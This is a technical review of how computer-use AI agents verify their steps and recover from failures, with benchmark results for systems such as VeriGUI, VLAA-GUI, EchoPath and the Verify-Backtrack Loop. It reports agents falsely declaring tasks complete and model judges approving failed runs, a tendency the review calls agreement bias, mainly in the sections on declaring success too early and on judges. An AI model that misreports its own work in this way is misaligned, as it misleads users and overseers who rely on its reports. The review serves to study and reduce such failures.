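Zhang and colleagues call the −0.5 case a miss because the model fails to recognise a successful step, but in practice it is a false alarm. They penalise the −2 case, a false acceptance, more heavily because the agent would continue as if the step had happened.

Suppose the model assigns probability $q$ to the previous step having failed. With these numbers, its expected score for the verdict is $(1-q) - 2q = 1 - 3q$ if it outputs SUCCESS and $q - 0.5(1-q) = 1.5q - 0.5$ if it outputs NO_CHANGE. The two are equal at $q = 1/3$, so the model does best to report a failure whenever $q$ is above one third. Equal penalties would put the threshold at one half, so this rule makes the model report failures somewhat more readily. On examples with 30% failures, a model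 that always output SUCCESS regardless of the screen would average 0.1, and a perfect checker would average 1.

Zhang and colleagues test recovery on invented failures of the same kind. The model recovers if its next action matches the one the human demonstrator took, and it loops if it repeats the failed action. In their simulated tasks, the model may use up to twice as many steps as the demonstrator. The smaller version of VeriGUI, with 3 billion parameters, gave these results:

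| Training | Recovery | Loops | Simulated tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, successes only | 29.7% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuning with invented failures | 45.5% | 26.5% | 13.3% |
| Full method | 51.1% | 24.3% | 16.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model better at single steps and worse at recovering from failures. This makes sense, since a model trained only on successful steps doesn't learn to check whether the last one worked. When invented failures made up 10% of the training data, the recovery rate was still only 30.3%. Raising their share from 30% to 50% brought no further gain in recovery and lowered accuracy on ordinary steps.

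Reinforcement learning helped only when it rewarded more than the action. With the action reward alone, recovery was 44.9%, about the same as after the first stage. Adding the reward for verdicts raised it to 48.1%, and adding the reward for expectations raised it to 51.1%. No test compared the unequal penalties with equal ones, so the effect of the −2 penalty is unknown.

The recovery rate doesn't measure how well a model checks its steps. Every case in the test is a failure, so false alarms don't lower the score, and to recover, the model must also choose the correct next action and hit the right spot. VeriGUI chose the right kind of action in 79.1% of cases and, when it did, hit the right target 64.6% of the time, so missed targets account for more than half of its failed recoveries. GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action less often than any other model in the comparison (11.0%) but recovered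 in only 21.9% of cases. It probably noticed many of the failures but then missed the target, as it often did on ordinary steps.

The larger version, with 7 billion parameters, recovered in 52.5% of cases and looped in 15.6%, against 34.1% and 23.5% for its base model. Both versions also did better on live software:

| Model | MiniWoB++ (small web tasks) | AndroidWorld (phone apps) |
|---|---|---|
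| 3B base model | 21.2% | 6.1% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 35.6% | 12.6% |
| 7B base model | 47.0% | 14.9% |
| UI-S1-7B, the best rival of that size | 56.6% | 22.7% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 59.7% | 25.1% |

The comparison with the base models is partly between trained and untrained phone agents. UI-S1-7B is a fairer comparison because it was also trained on GUI tasks, and VeriGUI completed about three more of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks than it did. Agent-SAMA completed 63.7% of AndroidWorld with GPT-4o, a far more capable model, so the choice of model matters much more here than the method of checking.

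Checking uses more tokens and time per step but shortens the run. VeriGUI-3B generated 45% more tokens per step than its base model and took 1.85 seconds per step instead of 1.06. Over a whole simulated run, it used only 6% more tokens and 26% more time, because runs fell from about 11 steps to about 8. The 7B version used slightly fewer tokens per run than its base model. These savings come from ending loops of repeated actions early, so an agent that rarely loops would save less.

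Checking each step also helped little with longer tasks. VeriGUI-3B completed 33.3% of simulated tasks with up to four steps, 14.5% of those with five to eight and 5.6% of those with nine or more. Zhang and colleagues accept that step checks can't replace planning.

### Every step, or only some?

Suppose a check costs $c$ times as much as a step, each step fails with probability $e$, and the agent checks after every $k$ steps. The checks then cost $c/k$ per step. An error goes unnoticed for about $k/2$ steps on average, and the agent has to redo that work, which costs about $ek/2$ per step. The total is lowest at

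$$k = \sqrt{2c/e}.$$

If 2% of steps fail and a check takes as long as a step, it is best to check every ten steps. If a check takes only a hundredth as long as a step, the agent should check after every step. The formula assumes that the agent can redo the work and that an error wastes only time. It doesn't apply to clicking Submit, because an error discovered late may lead to a second payment. Checking before the click matters too.

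SkillDroid roughly follows this pattern. Its comparison with the tree takes little compute and runs before every replayed step. When a model is in control, the agent can take at most 20 steps, and from the fifth step on it checks at every third step whether the task is already complete. These checks stop an agent that has reached the goal from carrying on and spoiling the result, but they don't examine the steps in between.

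SkillDroid runs one more check when the model marks the task as done. A program queries the phone, for instance by looking for the new contact in the contacts database. If the result isn't there, the model gets an error message and up to two more attempts. SkillDroid failed in 22 of 150 runs, and none of those failures was a false completion, compared with 8 of the 57 failures of an agent without stored skills. But each of the 15 types of task needed its own checking program, so an agent that meets an unfamiliar task has no such program. Programs of the same kind also decided whether a run counted as a success.

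Checks on a fixed schedule can easily miss important steps. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, let a small model do most of the work and train an even smaller one to spot milestones, steps that complete a meaningful part of the task. At each milestone, a stronger model receives the instruction, the actions since the last verified milestone and the screenshots from that milestone and the current one. It judges whether the agent has made progress and whether the result is still what the user wanted. If either answer is no, the stronger model takes over.

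They compared this with calling the stronger model every three, five or seven steps and reported the best of the three intervals:

| Benchmark | Fixed interval | Milestones and stuck detection |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 55.1% at $0.07 per task | 58.2% at $0.05 per task |
| WebArena (websites) | 52.5% at $0.24 per task | 58.8% at $0.21 per task |

The gap is larger on WebArena, where tasks take only about ten steps and a check at a fixed interval is more likely to come too early or too late. But the right-hand column also includes a second monitor, which calls the stronger model when the agent seems stuck, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from checking at milestones.

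The milestone detector is less reliable than its accuracy of 94.1% suggests. It finds 65% of the milestones, and 59% of the steps it flags are milestones. These figures imply that only about 7% of steps are milestones, so a detector that never flagged anything would be about 93% accurate. The detector reads only the small model's reasoning and actions, not the screen. If that reasoning wrongly states that the refund form has been filled in, the detector may still flag the step for checking, but if it misses the milestone, the mistake stays in place until the next milestone.

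*WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests checks at other moments. Its benchmark starts many tasks partway through, for example with a menu already open, so an agent following its usual plan will click the menu and close it. The paper's agent reviews its plan before starting, checks before each step whether the step is still needed, and examines the result after each action. With GPT-4o, it completed 26.0% of the tasks. This fell to 18.5% without the plan review, 19.8% without the check before each step, and 9.7% without the check after each action. A plain agent with none of these checks completed 8.5%, so the first two checks added only 1.2 percentage points without the third. However, the check after each action also allows up to three attempts at correction, so removing it also removes those repairs.

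An agent can also vary how deeply it checks. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which judges completed tasks, first looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the actions. If these don't show whether the task succeeded, it looks at earlier screenshots. If it still can't tell, it probes the system for changes that no screenshot shows. The same order would suit single steps, with the saved record as the last resort.

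## When the checker is wrong

A verifier can err by passing a step or task that failed (a false acceptance) or by reporting a failure where there was none (a false alarm). Authors call these false positives and false negatives, but they differ on which is which, because some use "positive" to mean success and others use it to mean error.

In the refund task, a false acceptance leaves 120.00 in the wrong field while the agent carries on. At the end of the task, a false acceptance leads the agent to tell the user that the refund has gone through when the customer has received nothing. A false alarm usually wastes a few steps, such as when the agent reopens a form that was already open, but after the agent has clicked Submit, it can lead to a second refund.

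### What an imperfect check is worth

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right and never repairs a failure completes a 50-step task 36% of the time. If a verifier catches 80% of the failed steps and 70% of repairs work, the agent recovers from 56% of its failures. Success per step rises from 98% to 99.12%, and success over 50 steps rises to 64%.

False alarms cancel part of this gain. If 5% of good steps set off an alarm and a tenth of the needless repairs do damage, the agent gets another 0.49% of its steps wrong, and its success rate over 50 steps falls to about 50%.

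In general, let $p$ be the chance that a step succeeds, $d$ the share of failures that the verifier catches and $r$ the share of repairs that work. Let $f$ be the share of good steps that raise an alarm and $h$ the share of needless repairs that do damage. Success per step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,d\,r - p\,f\,h.$$

Checking helps as long as the second term is larger than the third, so the break-even false-alarm rate is

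$$f^* = \frac{(1-p)\,d\,r}{p\,h} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.8 \times 0.7}{0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 11\%.$$

When the verifier's false-alarm rate is above break-even, the agent would do better without it. Even at a 5% false-alarm rate, well below break-even, most alarms are false. In 1,000 steps, 20 fail and the verifier catches 16 of them, but it also flags 49 of the 980 good steps.

The break-even rate falls as agents improve, because there are fewer failures to catch and more good steps to spoil. A verifier that helped an older agent can therefore harm a newer, better one. For an agent that gets 99.4% of steps right, roughly what Claude Opus 4.8's score on OSWorld-Verified implies, the break-even rate is 3.4%.

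The calculation assumes that all steps have the same rates and fail independently, that a repaired step is as good as one that worked the first time, and that any remaining failure or damage ruins the task. It also leaves out the steps that harmless false alarms use up. The most questionable number is $h$, which averages over actions as different as clicking "New refund" and clicking "Submit".

Measured rates can be worse than the ones assumed here. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work at a command line. They rebuilt the state in which each agent first had a complete solution and ran the official test on it in a fresh environment. The agents' own checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones, and the agents repaired 49% of the errors they found. Using these rates in the formula,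 and still assuming that a tenth of needless repairs do damage, gives a success rate of about 30% over 50 steps, which is lower than without checking.

That is only an illustration, since the rates describe whole solutions and not single clicks. In the experiment, the work that followed the first complete solution raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on average, because the first solutions were often wrong and left many errors to fix. For the same reason, only 52% of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were correct.

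### What the agent does after an alarm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested the damage directly, with agents that answer questions or act in a simulated household and don't use graphical interfaces. A small critic predicted whether the run would fail. When the predicted risk was high enough, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or added a warning to the agent's context. Given one sample from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time.

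On one set of questions, the critic's interventions cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38% or lower. With the same kind of critic, GLM-4.7's success rate fell by at most four percentage points, because it handled interruptions better.

They derive a break-even condition for whole tasks. If interventions rescue a share $R$ of the runs that would have failed and spoil a share $D$ of those that would have succeeded, they help only when the agent's failure rate without them exceeds $D/(R+D)$. In the household simulation, a pilot of 50 tasks with Qwen-3-8B gave $R$ of about 12% and $D$ of about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for interventions to help. It failed 89% of the time, and the best intervention in the full test gained 2.8 points. A pilot like this takes few runs and measures $h$ and $r$ together, so neither has to be guessed.

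In the extreme case, every alarm stops the run ($h = 1$), and the break-even rate in the 50-step example drops to 1.1%. Abrich (2026) makes the same point in *Screenshots Are Not State* with a critic that wrongly vetoes 5% of good steps. Over 25 steps, the chance of at least one false veto is $1 - 0.95^{25} \approx 72\%$. He proposes checking only the steps that commit a change, such as submitting a form or sending a message. Typical office workflows have one to three such steps among 15 to 60 actions. With three checks at the same 5%, the chance of a false veto falls to 14%.

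Abrich argues that this loses nothing, since an error can reach the stored records only through a committing step. That holds for the records, but an agent that opened the wrong invoice at step 4 may not detect the mistake until step 20.

His own system, CommitJIT, also shows how a strict check can lower one error rate but raise the other. In 52 runs of clinic administration tasks, the rate at which the agent wrongly claimed success fell from 61.5% to 1.9%. But the system handed 45 of the runs to a person, about 17 of them unnecessarily, and the share it completed correctly by itself fell from 38.5% to 11.5%. In a smaller test of 16 runs on business software, wrong claims fell from five to none and correct completions rose from 11 to 13.

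### Judges that approve what they are shown

When the verifier is a multimodal model, which reads images as well as text, its errors are mostly wrong approvals. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this tendency to approve whatever run the model is given "agreement bias".

The researchers collected about 1,300 runs. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the runs on imitation shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, and succeeded 47% of the time. UI-TARS-1.5 produced the runs on OSWorld, and succeeded 22% of the time. Each judge received the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, and answered success, partial success or failure, with partial success counted as failure. The reference verdicts came from the benchmarks' own scripts, after the researchers had corrected mistakes in those for the websites.

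The ordinary judges approved most good runs, but they also approved many bad ones. GPT-4.1 Mini rejected only 40% of the failed runs. Step-by-step reasoning and majority voting barely helped on the websites. Voting corrects occasional errors, but a single verdict on failed web runs was right only 48% of the time, so adding more votes did little to help. Limiting the judges to "success" or "failure" made the results worse, apparently because they then tended to count half-finished runs as successes.

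The judges did know what a good run should contain. Asked about the task alone, they could describe it, but faced with a run they wrote reasoning that justified what the agent had done. Andrade and colleagues therefore divide the judgment into two calls, which they call self-grounded verification:

1. The model gets the task and the first screenshot, and describes what a successful run would have to include.
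2. The model gets the whole run together with its own description, and judges the run against it.

If the task is to buy the cheapest product of some kind, the first call's output might include sorting by price. An agent that bought the first search result would then fail the second call, whereas an ordinary judge tends to pass it.

| Judge | Failed runs rejected, ordinary | Failed runs rejected, self-grounded | Good runs approved, ordinary | Good runs approved, self-grounded |
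|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 51% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

Stronger judges are less biased and benefit less from the method. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-5, so the gap has presumably narrowed further. However, the study also found that the bias grows when the agent is stronger relative to its judge, which is a reason not to save money by pairing a capable agent with a weaker verifier.

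The stricter verdicts also helped during live runs. An ordinary judge supervising the web agent raised its success rate from 45% to 46%. A self-grounded judge raised it to 54%, using 2.2 times as many tokens as the unsupervised agent. The self-grounded judge rejected good work in 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still succeeded in most of these, and only 0.8% of all tasks turned from success into failure. That is about one in nine of the tasks with a needless rejection, close to the one in ten assumed in the 50-step example, though MiniMax-M2.1 would have done much worse.

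### Building a stricter verifier

False acceptances also matter when the verifier selects training data. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a small web agent trained at Microsoft on 145,603 runs that had passed automatic verification. Three model-based judges examined the runs. The first read only text and judged whether the actions and final answer fitted the task. The second wrote a scoring rubric and required 80% of the points. The third compared the most informative screenshots with the agent's final answer. This caught invented details, such as a calorie count that no page had shown.

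The judges agreed with people in 83.3% of cases. They accepted 16.7% of failed runs and rejected 18.4% of successful ones. At these rates, about 17% of approved runs are really failures if half of the agent's runs succeed, and 45% are if only a fifth succeed. Approved examples are therefore least trustworthy on the hardest tasks, where good examples are scarcest.

A later Microsoft project aimed to reduce these errors. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Universal Verifier" for web tasks and the four principles behind it.

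Models tend to invent requirements that the user never stated, and to deduct points several times for one early mistake. The verifier therefore uses specific criteria that don't overlap, and writes them from the task alone, before it sees the run. When a single model call both wrote the criteria and scored the run against them, the criteria fitted what the agent had done, much the same problem that Andrade and colleagues found. Better criteria accounted for roughly half of the verifier's improvement.

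Process and outcome need separate scores, because a single score can't show both how well the agent worked and whether the user got the result. An agent that finds the right product and is then blocked by a login wall has worked well, but the user still doesn't have the product.

The third principle is to distinguish failures the agent could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong product, from those it could not, such as an item being out of stock. Only avoidable failures lower the process score. The fourth is that the verifier rates every screenshot against every criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for each. A judge that looks only at the last few screenshots, or at all of them at once, can miss a decisive moment in the middle.

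Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two widely used judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, on 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and another 106 labelled by outside annotators. The figures below are for the outcome, and each cell gives the in-house set first.

| Verifier | False acceptances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| The same judge, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
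| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| The same judge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

Putting a stronger model into the older judges mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. On the in-house set, WebVoyager's judge accepted far fewer failed runs but rejected nearly twice as many successful ones. The Universal Verifier, using the same model, made fewer errors of both types on that set, so the judge's design evidently matters.

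The checker still rejects almost a third of the good runs. That is acceptable for filtering training data, where the only loss is some usable examples. In a live agent it would be a serious fault, because the agent would keep returning to work it had already finished.

Human reviewers also seem to overlook failures in long runs. The outside annotators first judged the runs on their own. After seeing the verifier's reasoning, they reversed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may sometimes have deferred to a confident explanation, but the reversals still suggest that human labels are an imperfect standard for evaluating verifiers.

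### Agents that declare success too early

The most visible false acceptance is false completion, where the agent declares the task done when it is not, and it is also very common. When the agent in *CURA* attempted all 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks, 64 of its 71 failures ended with a claim of success, and none ended with the agent reporting failure.

Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) built an agent called VLAA-GUI, described in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*. A central model, the manager, operates the screen and can call on helpers to write code, locate targets and look up instructions. Another component, the Loop Breaker, makes the manager change course when it repeats itself. The researchers tested the agent with five models on OSWorld-Verified and WindowsAgentArena. It did best with Claude Opus 4.6, scoring 77.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Newer systems have since scored higher.

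For the completion check, the manager starts by turning the task into one to three conditions that it can confirm on the screen, for example that the ledger lists a refund of 120.00 for invoice 4417. It checks these conditions at every step and may declare the task finished only if all of them hold and the screen has stopped changing.

A declaration that the task is complete then triggers a second call to the same model, which acts as a judge. The judge receives the original instruction, in case the manager's conditions left something out, along with the current screenshot and recent history. It needs direct visual evidence for every requirement. Exact values must be readable somewhere, so a colour that looks right is not enough. Its instructions include "Prefer false negatives over false positives", meaning that it should prefer rejecting a completed task to accepting an incomplete one.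 If it approves the task but also lists missing steps or writes something like "not sure", a program overrides the approval. After a rejection, the manager receives the reasons and continues the task.

In one task, the user wanted the slide numbers in a presentation to be red. The manager changed one master slide and declared success, but the judge rejected this because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. The manager then looked up instructions, found a second master slide and changed that too. The judge rejected its second declaration of success because the file was still unsaved, and accepted its third.

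Results over the whole benchmark are more mixed:

| Model and step limit | Score without check | Score with check | False completions without | False completions with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | 68.5% | 71.1% | 98 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | 68.8% | 71.7% | 105 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | 66.0% | 63.1% | 97 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | 67.3% | 68.8% | 102 | 100 |

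False completions fell in every row, but only slightly at 100 steps. With the check in place, 92% of Sonnet's failed tasks and 86% of Gemini's still ended in a false claim of success.

Gemini at 50 steps is unusual because it had the largest drop in false completions but a lower score. Its failed tasks rose from about 121 to 137, and failures that ended without a false claim of completion rose from about 24 to 65. These counts suggest that the check stopped many premature claims, but the agent often couldn't finish the work in its remaining steps. Checks also used up steps in tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. At 15 steps, the check lowered Gemini's score by 11.3 points. Differences of five or ten tasks out of 361 may be partly chance, but the trend across the three step limits fits this explanation.

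Whether the 50-step result is a loss depends on how much harm a false claim of success does. The benchmark scores a false claim the same as a correctly reported failure, but the accounts team may well prefer an agent that stops and reports an unfinished refund to one that wrongly reports a finished refund, even if the first agent completes slightly fewer refunds.

Allowing more steps doesn't solve the problem either. *CANDID* (2026), a study of agents that run on local hardware, finds that fewer runs time out with a larger step budget, but more of those runs become false completions than successes. Checking also takes a lot of computation. On a subset of 60 tasks, adding VLAA-GUI's completion check to a basic agent raised the average number of actions from 17 to 27 and at least tripled the number of model calls, for a gain of about two points.

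### Can a model check its own work?

VLAA-GUI's judge is the same model as its manager, and both look at the same screen. If the manager misreads invoice 4471 as 4417, the judge may well misread it too. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies the idea to software written by agents, where a wrong program passes its tests if both rest on the same misunderstanding. Shared errors also limit what a second check can add. If two checks each catch 80% of failures and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If they always miss the same failures, they miss 20%, so the second check adds nothing.

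One remedy is to use a different model as the verifier. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) offers some support for this. It compared the mistakes Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made as judges and found that these mistakes overlapped on average by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks.

Other evidence is less encouraging about using a different model as the checker. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for cases where two models both accept a statement and its opposite, so both must be wrong about one of them. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not eliminate the shared ones. Andrade and colleagues likewise found agreement bias in judges from other families than the agent's. A different model therefore probably helps somewhat, but checkers don't fail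 mainly because they are the same model as the agent.

The information available to the verifier seems to matter more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that verifiers often share the agent's information, and reviews evidence that self-correction works better when the model gets outside feedback or checks its answer with independent questions. It also cites an experiment in which researchers planted faults in agents' tools. The agents flagged explicit error messages in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%. A refund to the wrong invoice is an error of the second kind. *Task-State Governance* (2026) does not let agents certify that their own tasks are complete, and it hides their reasoning from the verifier. But the verifier still relies on the screen, so it can't detect when the server has failed to save a record.

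*VeriCUA* provides the best answer to the worry about self-checking, because it used Gemini 3 Flash for both the agent and the verifier. On OSWorld, an ordinary judge using that model accepted 27.9% of the failed runs. When the verifier could also inspect files, databases and settings, it accepted 13.9%. In a set of scientific applications, the rate fell from 24.8% to 5.4%. Across the three test environments, the verifier rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports. The improvement came from giving the same model evidence the agent had not already misread.

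Access alone did not produce this gain. A program that the model wrote in advance to inspect the system still accepted 25.9% of the failed OSWorld runs, because such programs can query the wrong place. VeriCUA explores the application first and uses the agent's report only as a hint about where to look. It also withholds judgment when the evidence is inconclusive, as it did in 22% of the OSWorld runs. Those runs count as rejections, so withholding judgment accounts for part of the improvement. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites a similar result for another verifier, whose accuracy on OSWorld-Verified rose from 84.7% to 92.9% once it could probe the system.

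Fresh evidence still can't correct a misread instruction, as in openJiuwen's lowercase task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed command-line tasks and found 35 closing reports in which the agent certified its own work. In three of them, the agent had noticed the discrepancy that later caused it to fail the official test, but blamed it on something else. The agents had checked carefully enough, but against their own criteria. For the refund, someone in the accounts team has to state which invoice it applies to, how much to pay back and which records must not change.

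## Repairing a failed step without a new plan

Once an agent detects that a step has failed, it still has to determine how much work to redo. Local recovery keeps the user's goal, the completed work and the rest of the plan. Full re-planning discards the plan, and a restart discards both the plan and the completed work.

If the agent's click on "New refund" misses, the right invoice is still open and the next subgoal, filling in the form, still makes sense, so only the click needs repair. If a colleague has meanwhile cancelled the invoice, repairing the click won't help. Xu and colleagues likewise distinguish local defects, which call for a local repair and a new check, from changed prerequisites, which call for a revised plan and a new check of every result that depends on them. *Plover* (2026), a study of people steering GUI agents, finds that many failures are local.

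### From waiting to redoing the subgoal

Local repairs range from a second look at the screen to redoing a whole subgoal:

| Repair | In the refund task | Evidence that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and look again | Capture the screen after a pause | A loading sign, or an old page just after a click |
| Repeat the action | Click "New refund" again | The page has settled unchanged, and a second click can do no harm |
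| Find the target again | Locate the button in a new screenshot | The click landed beside the button, or the layout has shifted |
| Switch from mouse to keyboard or code | Reach the Amount field with the Tab key | The agent has chosen the right target but keeps missing it |
| Supply a missing precondition | Log in again, or select an invoice | A login page, a greyed-out button or an error message that names the cause |
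| Redo the subgoal | Clear the form and fill it in again | Several fields are wrong, or the agent can't tell which ones are right |

The repairs lower in the table generally take more steps and can disturb more finished work, so an agent that doesn't know why a step failed should start near the top. It can skip any repair that good evidence rules out, such as waiting or clicking again when a login page has appeared.

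*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* describes a run in which an agent looking for a page about ticket delivery found that the site was inaccessible. The agent first retried the same route by going back a page and then entering the address again, but neither step helped. It then changed what it had typed, using Ctrl+A to select the existing text and replacing it with the correct keywords, and completed the task.

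If the agent switches to code, its script can put "120.00" into a field without triggering the page's checks, so the form may look complete but be invalid.

### An amount in the wrong field

Suppose the agent has entered 4417 in the Invoice number field. It then aims for the Amount field but clicks one row too high, clears the field and types "120.00". The misplaced click has led it to enter a wrong value and delete a correct one.

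Waiting doesn't help because nothing is loading, and typing the amount again doesn't help because the cursor is still in the wrong field. The agent has to find the Amount field again. If it then just clicks there and types "120.00", the step will have its expected effect and a check of only the Amount field would pass, but the Invoice number field will still contain "120.00".

A full repair takes a few more steps:

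1. The agent holds off on Submit. Until then, the error probably exists only in the form, unless the system saves drafts automatically.
2. It clicks Invoice number, selects the contents with Ctrl+A and types "4417". It has to take the number from the task or its own history, since the form no longer shows it.
3. It looks for side effects. Some forms look up an invoice as soon as the cursor leaves the field, so the wrong number may have blanked the customer's name or changed the currency. If so, the agent clears the form and redoes the subgoal.
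4. It locates the Amount field in a new screenshot and enters "120.00". If the click misses again, it moves there with the Tab key.
5. It checks both fields and the rest of the form.

The agent can then submit the form and look for the refund in the ledger, as it had planned.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) scores repairs in this stricter way, counting a repair only if the agent has corrected the error and everything it should have left alone is intact at the end of the run. The tested agents call software functions instead of operating a screen. In one environment, 84 runs passed the task's own test, but 40 of these left the original error in place, and some of those 40 left a duplicate payment. Passing the task is therefore poor evidence that the agent has repaired its mistake.

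### EchoPath: a moved button or an outdated procedure

EchoPath, whose step verifier uses the four labels described earlier, replays procedures that have worked before. An agent first does the task in the usual way. If an outside test confirms the result, a model removes the detours and stores the remaining actions. The stored procedure also contains the conditions it needs, a small picture of each target and a list of text inputs that may change, such as a customer's name.

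When a similar task comes up, a program looks for each picture on the current screen, trying sizes from half to double the original. It clicks only if the best match scores at least 0.78 out of 1 and at least 0.02 more than the second-best match. The second condition helps prevent wrong clicks on pages with several identical buttons.

If the program can't safely carry out a step, Zhao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure:

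- **Local failure:** the step is still right, but the program can't pin down its target. The button may have moved, or the page may contain a lookalike.
- **Structural failure:** the procedure no longer fits. The wrong application may be open, a required document may be missing, or the previous step may have led somewhere unexpected.

The failure is local if "New refund" has moved to the other end of the toolbar, but structural if the accounts system now requires a reason code before it opens the form, because the recording has no step for entering one.

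For a local failure, EchoPath gives a model the current screenshot and the stored picture and asks it to find the target. The model may return the target's coordinates or, if a pop-up covers the target, choose one safe click that closes the pop-up. It may not advance the task in any other way or plan several steps. For a structural failure, EchoPath stops the replay and lets a planner continue from the current screen, with or without the recording as a guide.

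Zhao and colleagues tested replay on 159 tasks from OSWorld-Verified. They reduced the screen resolution between the first run and the replay so copying the old coordinates wouldn't work. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 145 of the tasks (91.2%), using a median of about 20,000 tokens and two minutes per task, compared with 572,000 tokens and four and a half minutes in the first runs. It completed 92.8% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 87.3% with Kimi K3.

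EchoPath reduces token use but doesn't improve reliability. Synapse, an older method that shows the model a recorded run as an example, completed 91.8% of the tasks with GPT-5.5 but used 29 times as many tokens. Since EchoPath stores only successful runs, every task in the test was one that an agent had already completed. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the replay needed a local repair or how often the repair worked, so the results are little help in judging the repair itself.

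In a test, the check that decides whether a replay may start wrongly accepted 11 of 50 unsuitable screens, most of which were meant to come from a different application. Later picture matching would probably stop many of these replays, but the check is too lenient to separate the two kinds of failure by itself.

### The Verify–Backtrack Loop

EchoPath can compare the screen with a recording, but a new task has none. The agent then has to work out whether the action failed, a prerequisite is missing or the subgoal was a mistake. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a stack of goals for this purpose. The user's instruction is at the bottom, every other goal serves the one below it (its parent), and the agent works on the goal at the top.

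1. **Verify.** A model examines the top goal when it becomes active, after a failed action and after any significant change in the environment. It judges whether the goal still serves the instruction and whether the agent can attempt it now.
2. **Adjust the stack.** If the goal is complete, the controller removes it and the agent continues with the parent. If the goal no longer serves the instruction, the controller also returns to the parent, and verifies that goal in turn. If the goal is useful but blocked, the controller puts the missing prerequisite on top. The prerequisite must be concrete, such as "log in", and not something vague like "explore the page".
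3. **Act.** The agent works on the top goal. It also does this if the verifier is unsure whether the goal is ready, or can't name a usable prerequisite.
4. **Diagnose.** After two consecutive failures on the same goal, the model picks one of four causes. For a missing prerequisite, the controller adds it to the stack. For a temporary fault, the agent tries again. If the subgoal was the wrong one or the path can't be rescued, the controller returns to the parent.

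Liu and colleagues call the return to a parent goal "backtracking", but it changes only the plan. It does not undo the agent's earlier actions in the application, so restoring an earlier state would need a separate mechanism.

Suppose the agent's session expires just before it clicks "New refund", and the click brings up a login page. The goal "open the refund form" is still useful but blocked, so the controller puts the goal "log in" on top of it. Once the agent has logged in, the controller removes "log in", and the agent clicks "New refund" again without changing the rest of the plan.

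Something similar happened in the experiments when an agent had to settle a shared dinner bill through a simulated payment app. Its first request failed because it hadn't logged in. The agent with the loop then logged in and passed all ten of the task's tests. An ordinary agent using the same model alternated between unauthorised requests and faulty login attempts until it ran out of steps.

None of the three test environments was graphical. In AppWorld, agents write code that calls simulated apps, while ALFWorld and ScienceWorld simulate a household and a laboratory in text. The table gives success rates on AppWorld's harder tasks and on ALFWorld, including versions of the loop with one part removed:

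| Environment and model | Ordinary agent | Full loop | No verification | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% | 30.7% | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| AppWorld, GPT-4o | 30.2% | 31.7% | 29.5% | 26.6% |
| AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 60.0% | 52.5% | 51.6% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 81.3% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 79.9% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-4o | 85.1% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 82.8% |
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.3% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.3% |

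On ScienceWorld, the full loop improved results by 7 to 14 percentage points. The gains are uneven, and with it GPT-4o completed only six more of 417 AppWorld tasks. All three models are also well behind the current best models, which may need less help noticing that they have to log in.

In eight of the twelve tests with a part removed, the agent did worse than an ordinary agent with no stack. Without diagnosis, an agent can keep working on a goal that the verifier wrongly marks as ready. But removing diagnosis also removed the limit on retries, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the lack of a diagnosis and how much from the lack of a retry limit.

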